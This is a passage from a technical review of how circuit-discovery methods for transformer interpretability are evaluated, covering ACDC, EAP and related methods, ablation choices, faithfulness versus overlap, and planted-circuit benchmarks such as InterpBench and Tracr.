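That last step doesn't follow from the table above. ACDC beat both other methods throughout only when the searches used KL divergence and corrupted prompts, and EAP cannot use KL divergence. With the task's own measure, HISP, which works much like EAP, was well ahead of ACDC on IOI edges. Syed and colleagues were surprised that an approximation could beat the real ablations it approximates, but the ACDC paper's appendix had already reported a similar result. Syed and colleagues got their best results on Docstring by pruning the graph with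 EAP and then searching what remained with ACDC.

Other papers got different orders. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC by using lower-precision arithmetic, gives ACDC an AUROC of 0.98 on IOI with KL divergence and EAP only 0.71. On Greater-Than, ACDC leads by 0.91 to 0.83 with KL divergence, but EAP leads by 0.89 to 0.87 with the task's own measure. (InterpBench, a set of models with planted circuits, also puts ACDC ahead of EAP.)

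The disagreement about ACDC's own score is more worrying than the disagreement about which method wins. On IOI, with the task's own measure, *PAHQ* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for ACDC, while Conmy and colleagues reported 0.589 for edges and 0.777 for nodes. The larger difference, 0.38 for edges, exceeds the gap of 0.27 between ACDC and EAP in the same *PAHQ* column. It is therefore not safe to compare AUROCs from different papers, even for the same method and task.

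*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) introduced CD-T and reported a higher AUROC for it than for EAP or ACDC, partly because CD-T was good at finding the negative and backup name movers. *IBCircuit* (2026) reported that its method was better than ACDC, SP and attribution patching at recovering IOI nodes, but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

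### Circuits that overlap well and perform badly

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues raised the more basic objection that Syed and colleagues had not tested whether EAP's circuits were faithful. They tested this on GPT-2 small with six tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, naming a capital's country, naming a thing's category, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a profession such as "nurse". They compared EAP and EAP-IG with activation patching, which performs the ablations whose effects EAP only estimates. For each method, they built circuits ranging from 30 edges to 1,000 or 2,000 and looked for small ones that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

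EAP-IG's circuits were usually at least as faithful as EAP's. EAP-IG led by about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 at every size on the capitals task. On IOI, both methods leveled off at about 0.6, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. On verb agreement, EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges. It missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit.

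Verb agreement also provides a case where overlap and faithfulness rank EAP and EAP-IG in opposite orders. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from activation patching, but it was far less faithful. That reference circuit was found by another algorithm rather than by hand. Against the hand-found circuits, the two methods recovered IOI edges about equally well and EAP-IG did better on Greater-Than, so the two scores did not clearly disagree about which method was better.

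High overlap with a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee high faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes, and its faithfulness was 0% on IOI and 51% on Greater-Than. A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still lack an edge that they depend on. The IOI reference they used leaves out MLPs, so a circuit could match it almost perfectly without the edge into the first MLP, but they don't say whether that edge explains the 0%.

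They argue for faithfulness because researchers study a circuit as a simpler stand-in for the model, and if it behaves differently from the model, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong. Unlike overlap, faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, so it works for behaviors that nobody has explained yet. Overlap also counts a crucial edge the same as a trivial one. They suggest that papers publish a score for each edge so that later comparisons can weight edges by importance.

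But they don't claim that faithfulness is enough, because a circuit may reach it by leaving out components that work against the answer. They suspect this of their own best circuit for naming categories, which reached full faithfulness while circuits built from real ablations did not. Overlap with a hand-found circuit would be a useful check for such omissions if that circuit were known to be complete. Across pairs of tasks, the node overlap of two circuits correlated at 0.86 with how well each performed the other's task, though moderate overlaps did not predict this performance reliably. Faithfulness is also a problematic measure because it changes with the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues showed.

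*CircuitKIT* repeated the comparison with six methods on IOI, and overlap and faithfulness gave sharply different results. It measured overlap between each method's top 15 heads and 15 heads from the hand-found circuit, and measured faithfulness by zero-ablating everything outside the method's circuit. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP.

| Method | Hand-found heads recovered (of 15) | Faithfulness |
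|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.217 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.698 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 1.000 |

Leaving out the tie between EAP and EAP-IG, the two scores rank 9 of the 14 pairs of methods in opposite orders. Five of those nine involve CD-T, which has the best faithfulness but recovers none of the hand-found heads, despite its high AUROC in the paper that introduced it. These are single runs with one random seed. The overlap column covers only each method's top heads, whereas the faithfulness test keeps the whole circuit, so CD-T's circuit may well contain some hand-found heads at lower ranks. According to the toolkit, ACDC scores low because its edges, which vary in number, had to be converted into a fixed number of nodes. ACDC's position in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well its search works.

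### When the reference is wrong

A search can have low overlap with a reference circuit because the search failed, or because the people who made the reference left out relevant parts or included irrelevant ones. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Docstring circuit, it found a head that the original researchers had at first omitted and later added to improve performance. It also left out two heads that they had included, which turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used.

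The Docstring reference has a bigger problem because it can't do the task. The original researchers had proposed its edges but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-edge circuit, its average logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave wrong argument names higher logits than the right one. A very similar 34-edge circuit found by ACDC scored −1.7, while two larger ACDC circuits, with 98 and 258 edges, scored 0.32 and 0.58. ACDC's AUROC of 0.982 on Docstring, the highest in the table for language tasks, therefore measures how well ACDC recovers a circuit that can't do the task.

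The other two references perform better but aren't exact. The IOI circuit keeps 79% of the model's logit difference on the ACDC paper's prompts. Wang and colleagues had described it as groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. Most of the 1,041 edges therefore come from this rule, and nobody had tested them individually. For Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues left out more than half the edges the published description implies, because those edges would have dominated the circuit. Hanna and colleagues excluded MLPs from the IOI reference, so their paper and the ACDC paper used different references for IOI.

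An imperfect reference doesn't automatically produce a wrong ranking. Suppose the people who made it included each edge that really matters with probability $r$, and each edge that doesn't with a smaller probability $q$. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated to what the search methods choose. A candidate with $n$ edges, of which $t$ really matter, then has an expected overlap of

$$rt + q(n-t) = qn + (r-q)\,t$$

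For candidates of equal size, this increases with $t$, so the better candidate still has the higher expected overlap. The mistakes shrink the gap, multiplying it by $r-q$.

A method can score higher by making the same mistakes as the reference circuit. Suppose 100 edges matter, and the reference contains 70 of them plus 30 that do nothing. A search that returns exactly the 100 edges that matter overlaps with the reference on 70. A search that returns 100 edges including 80 from the reference ranks higher, even though only 55 of those 80 matter.

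On IOI, the comparison could easily favor HISP and SP over ACDC. HISP and SP choose nodes and then include every edge between them, much as Conmy and colleagues built the reference circuit. ACDC removes edges one by one, so it may score lower for dropping edges that never mattered. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

David Bau nonetheless thinks, in the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that ACDC's main contribution was the idea of testing search algorithms against known circuits, more than the algorithm itself. He thinks this idea has held up reasonably well. That seems right if the circuit really is known, but the Docstring example shows that a published circuit may not be.

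### One behavior, many circuits

Even a correct reference may be only one of several correct answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in which a model should output "D" after reading "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control group that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five groups, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

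In the largest model, the average edge overlap was only 0.385 between two circuits from the same group and 0.366 between circuits from different groups. But the circuits were largely interchangeable. When tested on the prompts from another run in the same group, they kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the edges unique to one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as it did on that group. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

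To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the circuits for the copying task probably are interchangeable, at least at the level of whole components. A smaller study of verb agreement also found that different circuits transferred well.

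Two runs of ACDC can produce circuits that both work but differ on most edges. An overlap of 0.4 with a hand-found circuit could likewise arise because more than one circuit works. The study included no hand-found circuit, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement on IOI has this cause.

The paper also found a problem with how researchers test circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, which the paper calls source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. The difference was largest for the edges common to all five groups in the largest model, which had an accuracy of about 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level. The complete circuits had 0.88 at edge level, so source-level scoring can make a small fragment look as good as a whole circuit.

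At edge level and equal circuit size, ACDC was far more accurate than EAP-IG. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits had accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, and EAP-IG's had 0.02 to 0.15. In these models, EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy. Part of this gap may come from how edges were selected, since keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave a circuit disconnected. Hanna and colleagues had used a greedy procedure to reduce that problem.

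*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates the hand-found circuit as a candidate instead of using it as the reference. It tests whether the hand-found, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits for IOI and Docstring explain the model's errors. On IOI, the model got 135 of the 13,000 prompts set aside for finding circuits wrong, or about 1%. A circuit that answered all of them correctly would therefore agree with the model 99% of the time but explain none of its errors.

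## Experiments that change only the ablation or the output measure

When two papers disagree about which search method is best, the cause may be the search or the test. Some studies isolate the test's effect on the score by keeping a circuit or component fixed and changing only the ablation or the output measure. These studies can't show which test is right, though, because nobody knows the correct score.

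### The IOI circuit's 87%

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model (for example, into heads and MLPs or into neurons)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to start from the original prompt and destroy information, or from the corrupted prompt and restore it
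- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes, taking into account the token positions where each head is supposed to act. Ablating edges instead gives a substantially higher score. Node ablation keeps every edge between the retained nodes, including edges that Wang and colleagues never proposed. Edge ablation removes those extra edges, and since the score rises, they seem on balance to weaken the preference for the correct name.

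Resample ablation gives lower scores than mean ablation. The difference is highly significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions the circuit specifies, also lowers the score. With mean ablation, the score rises steadily as the average includes more prompts; Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. This is likely because an average over few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model toward particular wrong answers.

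Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit if it had scored above 100% or below 0%, and might have included different edges. They recommend using edge ablation to test a circuit that is specified as a set of edges. None of this shows a rank reversal, because a change of ablation could raise every circuit's score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

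### How the ablation sets the task

The sports-facts circuit is a more extreme case. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed a circuit for how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They mean-ablated the edges outside it and counted how often the correct sport had the highest logit of the three. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead, the circuit got 0% right. The replacement activations came from prompts about athletes in a different sport, so they pushed the model toward a wrong answer. With everything ablated, the model also scored 0% under resample ablation, but about 33% under mean ablation, the rate expected from guessing. Nanda and colleagues only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

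*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance, partly because only mean ablation keeps an activation's average over prompts. This difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one component adds 5 to the logits of both names in an IOI prompt. A second adds 1 to the right name and subtracts 1 from the wrong one, which averages to 0 for each name over many prompts. Some other word always has a logit of 3. Keeping one component and ablating the other gives these accuracies, with ties broken at random:

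| Component kept | Zero | Mean | Resample, from a prompt with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both names | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses between the names | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under zero ablation, keeping only the second component leaves the other word with the highest logit, so the model never gives the right answer. Under mean ablation the model is always right, because the first component's average activation still raises the logits of both names. The logit difference would not show this reversal, because it leaves out the other word and ranks the second component higher in all three columns.

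Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits a circuit that only has to choose the name, given that one comes next. (This assumes an average over IOI-like prompts. An average over general text would remove most of the name signal too.)

They show the consequence in a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". The edge from the input to the second layer's attention head matters only because it carries the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them intact, while zero ablation removes them. The correct circuit therefore includes the edge under zero ablation but can omit it under resample ablation.

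Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit, but searched with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and adapted SP and HISP to choose edges. ACDC, SP and HISP then all recovered the circuit perfectly, on both this model and the list-reversing program. The earlier differences between the methods on these two models came from the set-up, so they are weak evidence of which method searches better.

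### Noise, probability and single components

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran a model on a corrupted prompt, put back one component's activation from the original prompt, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key words, while token replacement changes those words to similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

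On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of five neighboring MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but not under token replacement. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. However, token replacement gave a sharper result than noise did on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

On IOI, Zhang and Nanda found different important heads under the two corruptions, whichever output measure they used. Head 0.10 (head 10 in the first layer) seemed to hurt performance under noise, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signaling that a name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, especially in early layers. The name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads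 that steer attention away from the repeated name brought back the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a reason to distrust the noise results regardless of which heads the published circuit contains.

The output measure also affects which heads are detected. With token replacement, logit difference and KL divergence both detected head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, but probability didn't. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. Restoring head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, about three quarters of the possible drop, so it wasn't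 counted. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability was 0.0005 before they restored any heads. Probability then missed both negative name movers, while logit difference could still detect them.

Under noise, the output measure also changed which token position ranked higher. The MLPs' total effect at the last token of the subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower") was 1.74 times their effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by the logit difference. This matters because Meng and colleagues used noise and probability in 2022 when they proposed that models retrieve facts at the last subject token. Under token replacement, the last token had the larger effect on both measures, by a factor of 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference.

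Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by token replacement and measuring the output with the logit difference. Their argument against using probability as the measure is strong when corruption leaves the right answer with almost no probability, because that probability then has almost no room to fall and can't be used to find components that hurt the right answer.

### Is one ablation canonical?

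Li and Janson argue that measuring a component's importance means asking how well the model could have performed without it. Let $\mathcal{M}_A(X, a)$ be the model's output on prompt $X$ when the constant $a$ replaces component $A$'s activation. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the full model's output. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

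No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, so it can't be below the lowest of them. This covers zero, mean and random-resample ablation, and Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under those three to spoofing (false information in the replacement). The proof doesn't cover matched corrupted prompts, because they share most of their words with the original and the replacement may still carry useful information.

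The choice of ablation affects how well a circuit scores. On IOI, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had a KL divergence 32% lower under optimal ablation than under matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. The hand-found IOI circuit also came much closer to the best available under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, searches found circuits that were smaller than the hand-found one and had losses 84% to 85% lower.

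Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation, since careful manual work presumably found the important parts. I give this argument little weight as stated, because we can't be sure the hand-found circuit is correct.

 

The searches also fit new constants for each circuit, and those constants may make up for parts the circuit lacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

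Their search method, which learns a mask over edges, beat ACDC and EAP at every circuit size on IOI and Greater-Than under all four ablations they tried, though the size of the gaps between methods depended on the ablation.

The opposing view is that each question has its own correct ablation. Zero ablation suits asking what would rebuild a behavior from nothing, and resampling from a matched prompt suits asking what makes the model answer two prompts differently. Optimal ablation doesn't replace either. Its constant can encode anything that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so it can't show which parts supply that fact. The proof shows that optimal ablation is the best choice for Li and Janson's question, but not that everyone who studies circuits should ask that question.

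Practical limits also affect the choice of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits with mean ablation, which critics say can put the model in states it never normally enters and remove variation the model depends on. The paper defends mean ablation partly because a stricter test, which draws replacements from the full range of training text, was much harder to pass.

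### Rescoring the same circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* directly tests whether the ablation changes how circuits rank, because it scores the same circuits in three ways. The scores measure faithfulness in logit difference, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Edge Pruning is another method that learns a mask over edges.

| Task | Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
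| IOI | Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI | ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring | Hand-found | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

If the score closest to 1 is best, Edge Pruning ranks last of the four IOI circuits under mean ablation and first under resample ablation, and four of the six pairs of circuits switch order. Most of this reordering happens because scores overshoot 1. If a higher score is better, Edge Pruning ranks first under both ablations, and only ACDC and EAP-IG switch order, with scores that differ by just 0.018 under resample ablation.

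The Docstring reversal doesn't depend on how one treats overshooting. The hand-found circuit clearly beats EAP-IG's under mean ablation and loses to it under resample ablation. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 10,000 test prompts, though the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. EAP-IG had an advantage under resample ablation because the researchers had chosen its circuit for reaching 0.85 under that ablation on separate prompts. The circuits also differ greatly in size, so the table compares particular circuits and can't be used to rank the methods that found them.

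*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behavior in fewer edges, tested its circuits with matched corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, its Docstring circuits for two models had an accuracy of 0.00, while a third model's circuit still had 0.92. The paper suggests that results depend more on the type of ablation as the share of ablated edges grows.

This would fit the stable results from studies that ablate only a small part of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, on six tasks and five models. They ablated the circuit itself and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they ablated random components of the same number and type, as a share of the model's original accuracy. For circuits of heads and MLPs, EAP-IG led by 0.56 to 0.11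 under zero ablation and by 0.59 to 0.14 under mean ablation. For circuits of single neurons, EAP-IG led by 0.49 to 0.45 under mean ablation, and RelP led by 0.50 to 0.49 under zero ablation, which is too close to count as a reversal.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a chosen set of heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation chosen for each prompt.

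Ablating a single component can still give quite different results depending on what replaces its output. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) studied the first MLP in GPT-2 small on factual prompts. Replacing its output with one from another prompt disturbed the model's answer 2.3 times as much as replacing it with zeros, measured on the same scale. In one example, this moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. The MLP ranks first of 24 components on the paper's score and ninth on a standard zero-ablation score. The two scores may also differ in other ways, so the replacement value may not explain the whole change in rank.

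## Tests on models with known mechanisms

Some researchers build a mechanism into a model themselves so that they know the correct answer. They either compile the model's weights from a program or train the model to follow a circuit chosen in advance, then check whether a search method finds that mechanism.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. The compiler turns an instruction that changes the value at each position separately into an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values into an attention head. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the model's running sum, so variables never interfere with one another.

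One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers over the positions so far. For "x a c x" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input and two hold the computed variables. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer, so a search method that keeps them has made a mistake.

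Miller and colleagues showed that even for this program, the correct set of edges depends on which ablation is used. Compiled models are also very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero.

### Models trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to have known circuits and more realistic weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training uses interchange interventions, another name for resample ablation, and has three losses:

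- The first makes the same interchange in the program and in the transformer, and penalizes any difference between their outputs. This pushes each circuit node to carry the variable assigned to it.
- The second interchanges a node outside the circuit and penalizes any departure from the correct output.
- The third penalizes wrong answers when there is no interchange.

The second loss is new. Without it, nodes outside the circuit still affected the output, even though the circuit nodes behaved as planned. With it, no single outside node in the 16 main program-based models changed more than 9% of the outputs under resample ablation. Under zero ablation, however, an outside node in one model changed every output. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

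Ablating all the outside nodes together is a harder test. With mean ablation, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Training had interchanged only one outside node at a time, so the others could learn to compensate for it. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues trained 69 later models by interchanging a random half of the outside nodes together.

### How the search methods rank

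Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 main models and computed each method's AUROC over edges. ACDC did best, followed closely by EAP-IG and a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges. The original version of subnetwork probing, which masks nodes, came fourth, and EAP came last. The middle column below gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model.

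| ACDC against | Chance that ACDC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.03 |

Five methods make ten pairs, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons requires p-values below 0.005. By this standard, EAP is significantly worse than each of the other four methods, and ACDC and EAP-IG are significantly better than node-level subnetwork probing. The differences among the top three methods are not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.10 only means that the test on 16 models didn't detect a difference between them.

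Syed and colleagues found EAP ahead of ACDC on two of three tasks with hand-found circuits, but ACDC was far ahead on the planted circuits. The two sets of tests used different models as well as different reference circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them until the interchange tests gave 100% accuracy. Small gradients would hurt EAP more than EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points. The benchmark may also favor ACDC, because training removed the effect of interchanging nodes outside the circuit, and ACDC looks for edges that can be interchanged without effect.

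EAP does well on at least one set of known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), its median edge AUROC was higher than the 0.945 of the paper's own graph-learning method. EAP-IG and ACDC also had similar AUROCs, but the graph-learning method recovered fewer true edges when circuits were limited to the size of the true one. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference well because it also counts much larger circuits.

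### Planted and discovered circuits under the same tests

Researchers can also use a planted circuit to evaluate a check, because the true circuit should pass any sound check. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied three checks to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models.

The preservation check tests whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. A circuit passes unless the data show that its chance of outperforming the model differs from one half by more than 0.1. The localization check ablates the circuit and tests whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. The minimality check measures the effect of removing each edge of the circuit. It compares this with the effect of removing an edge from a random path that has been added to the circuit. If an edge of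 the circuit matters no more than these presumably useless ones, the circuit isn't minimal.

| Circuit | Share of prompts where it beats the model | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | always tied | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 0.10 | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | 0.24 | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 0.07 | fail | fail | fail |

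The induction circuit belongs to a two-layer model that continues repeated text, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. This circuit does best on localization and minimality, but the rate at which it outperforms the model is furthest from one half. The IOI circuit's rate is closest to one half, but it fails the other two checks. These checks also rank circuits differently, even though each measures a property that a good circuit should have.

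The planted circuits' perfect record is less informative than it looks, because the preservation test couldn't run on circuits whose output is identical to the model's by design. The induction circuit had an advantage because ACDC found it using zero ablation and the researchers tested it the same way. Docstring is listed as passing minimality in the main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half its edges matter more than the random ones. Passing preservation or localization means only that no failure was detected in the data, and the researchers didn't measure how often the tests miss a real failure.

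Removing about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, changed faithfulness little, which confirms that these reference circuits contain many superfluous edges. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

When ablation used corrupted prompts, ablating only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

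### Equal-sized circuits around a reference

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. Of its 14 tasks, four have published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small has to produce the letters of an acronym. The other ten use InterpBench models.

The main faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence from the full model, averaged over 100 validation prompts. The yardstick $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit gives the same top answer as the full model, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counts answers that are correct.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, the score misranks the pair when

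$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

$Q$ always uses resample ablation, while $F$ can use resample, mean or zero ablation. For each test prompt, resample ablation here takes replacement activations from three other prompts.

The researchers first tested the scores without any search method. They replaced some of each reference circuit's edges with the same number from outside it, except for Acronym, where they swapped attention heads. The edits ranged from one swap to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions of each size. The table shows how often KL divergence misranked two edited circuits, with the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the wrong one in parentheses.

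| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing by KL divergence under zero ablation was slightly worse than chance. The reference circuit had a $Q$ of 99.7%, and circuits with half their edges swapped averaged 56%, yet KL divergence under zero ablation ranked the edited circuit above the reference in 26 of 30 comparisons. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation on IOI, where KL divergence wrongly ranked an edited circuit above the reference in 4% of pairs under zero ablation and 34% under mean ablation.

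The InterpBench results are more extreme. On one task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that included the planted circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. But training made nodes outside the circuit irrelevant only under resample ablation, so there is no reason to expect the planted circuit to score better under zero ablation.

### Circuits that search methods return

The second experiment used 1,680 circuits found by repeated runs of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing, all the same size as the reference. The researchers removed duplicates and compared circuits only within a task, as before, and now also only within a method. The first three columns below give KL misranking rates for the four pretrained-model tasks, again with the average loss in points.

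| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero | InterpBench, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) |

These rates don't show which search methods are better. When a method's circuits are all about equally good, many pairs are nearly tied, so they are easy to misrank, but misranking them matters little. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling on the pretrained models, but its circuits had an average $Q$ of 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than. On InterpBench its rate is low partly because many of its circuits have exactly the same $Q$, and such ties count as not misranked.

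The methods can be compared by the average $Q$ of their circuits, and their order depends on the task. Edge-level subnetwork probing had the highest average on Greater-Than and Docstring and the lowest on IOI and Acronym. On Acronym it averaged 33%, while the other methods averaged 83% to 86%. Size, ablation and score were the same throughout, so a ranking from one task may not carry over to another.

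### KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference

The researchers then replaced KL divergence with the logit difference and the probability difference, keeping the circuits and $Q$ the same. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, pooled across the tasks in each group.

| Circuits | Ablation | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, all 14 tasks | resample | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
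| | mean | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| | zero | 33.0% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| Search results, pretrained models | resample | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| | mean | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| | zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Search results, InterpBench | resample | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| | mean | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| | zero | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

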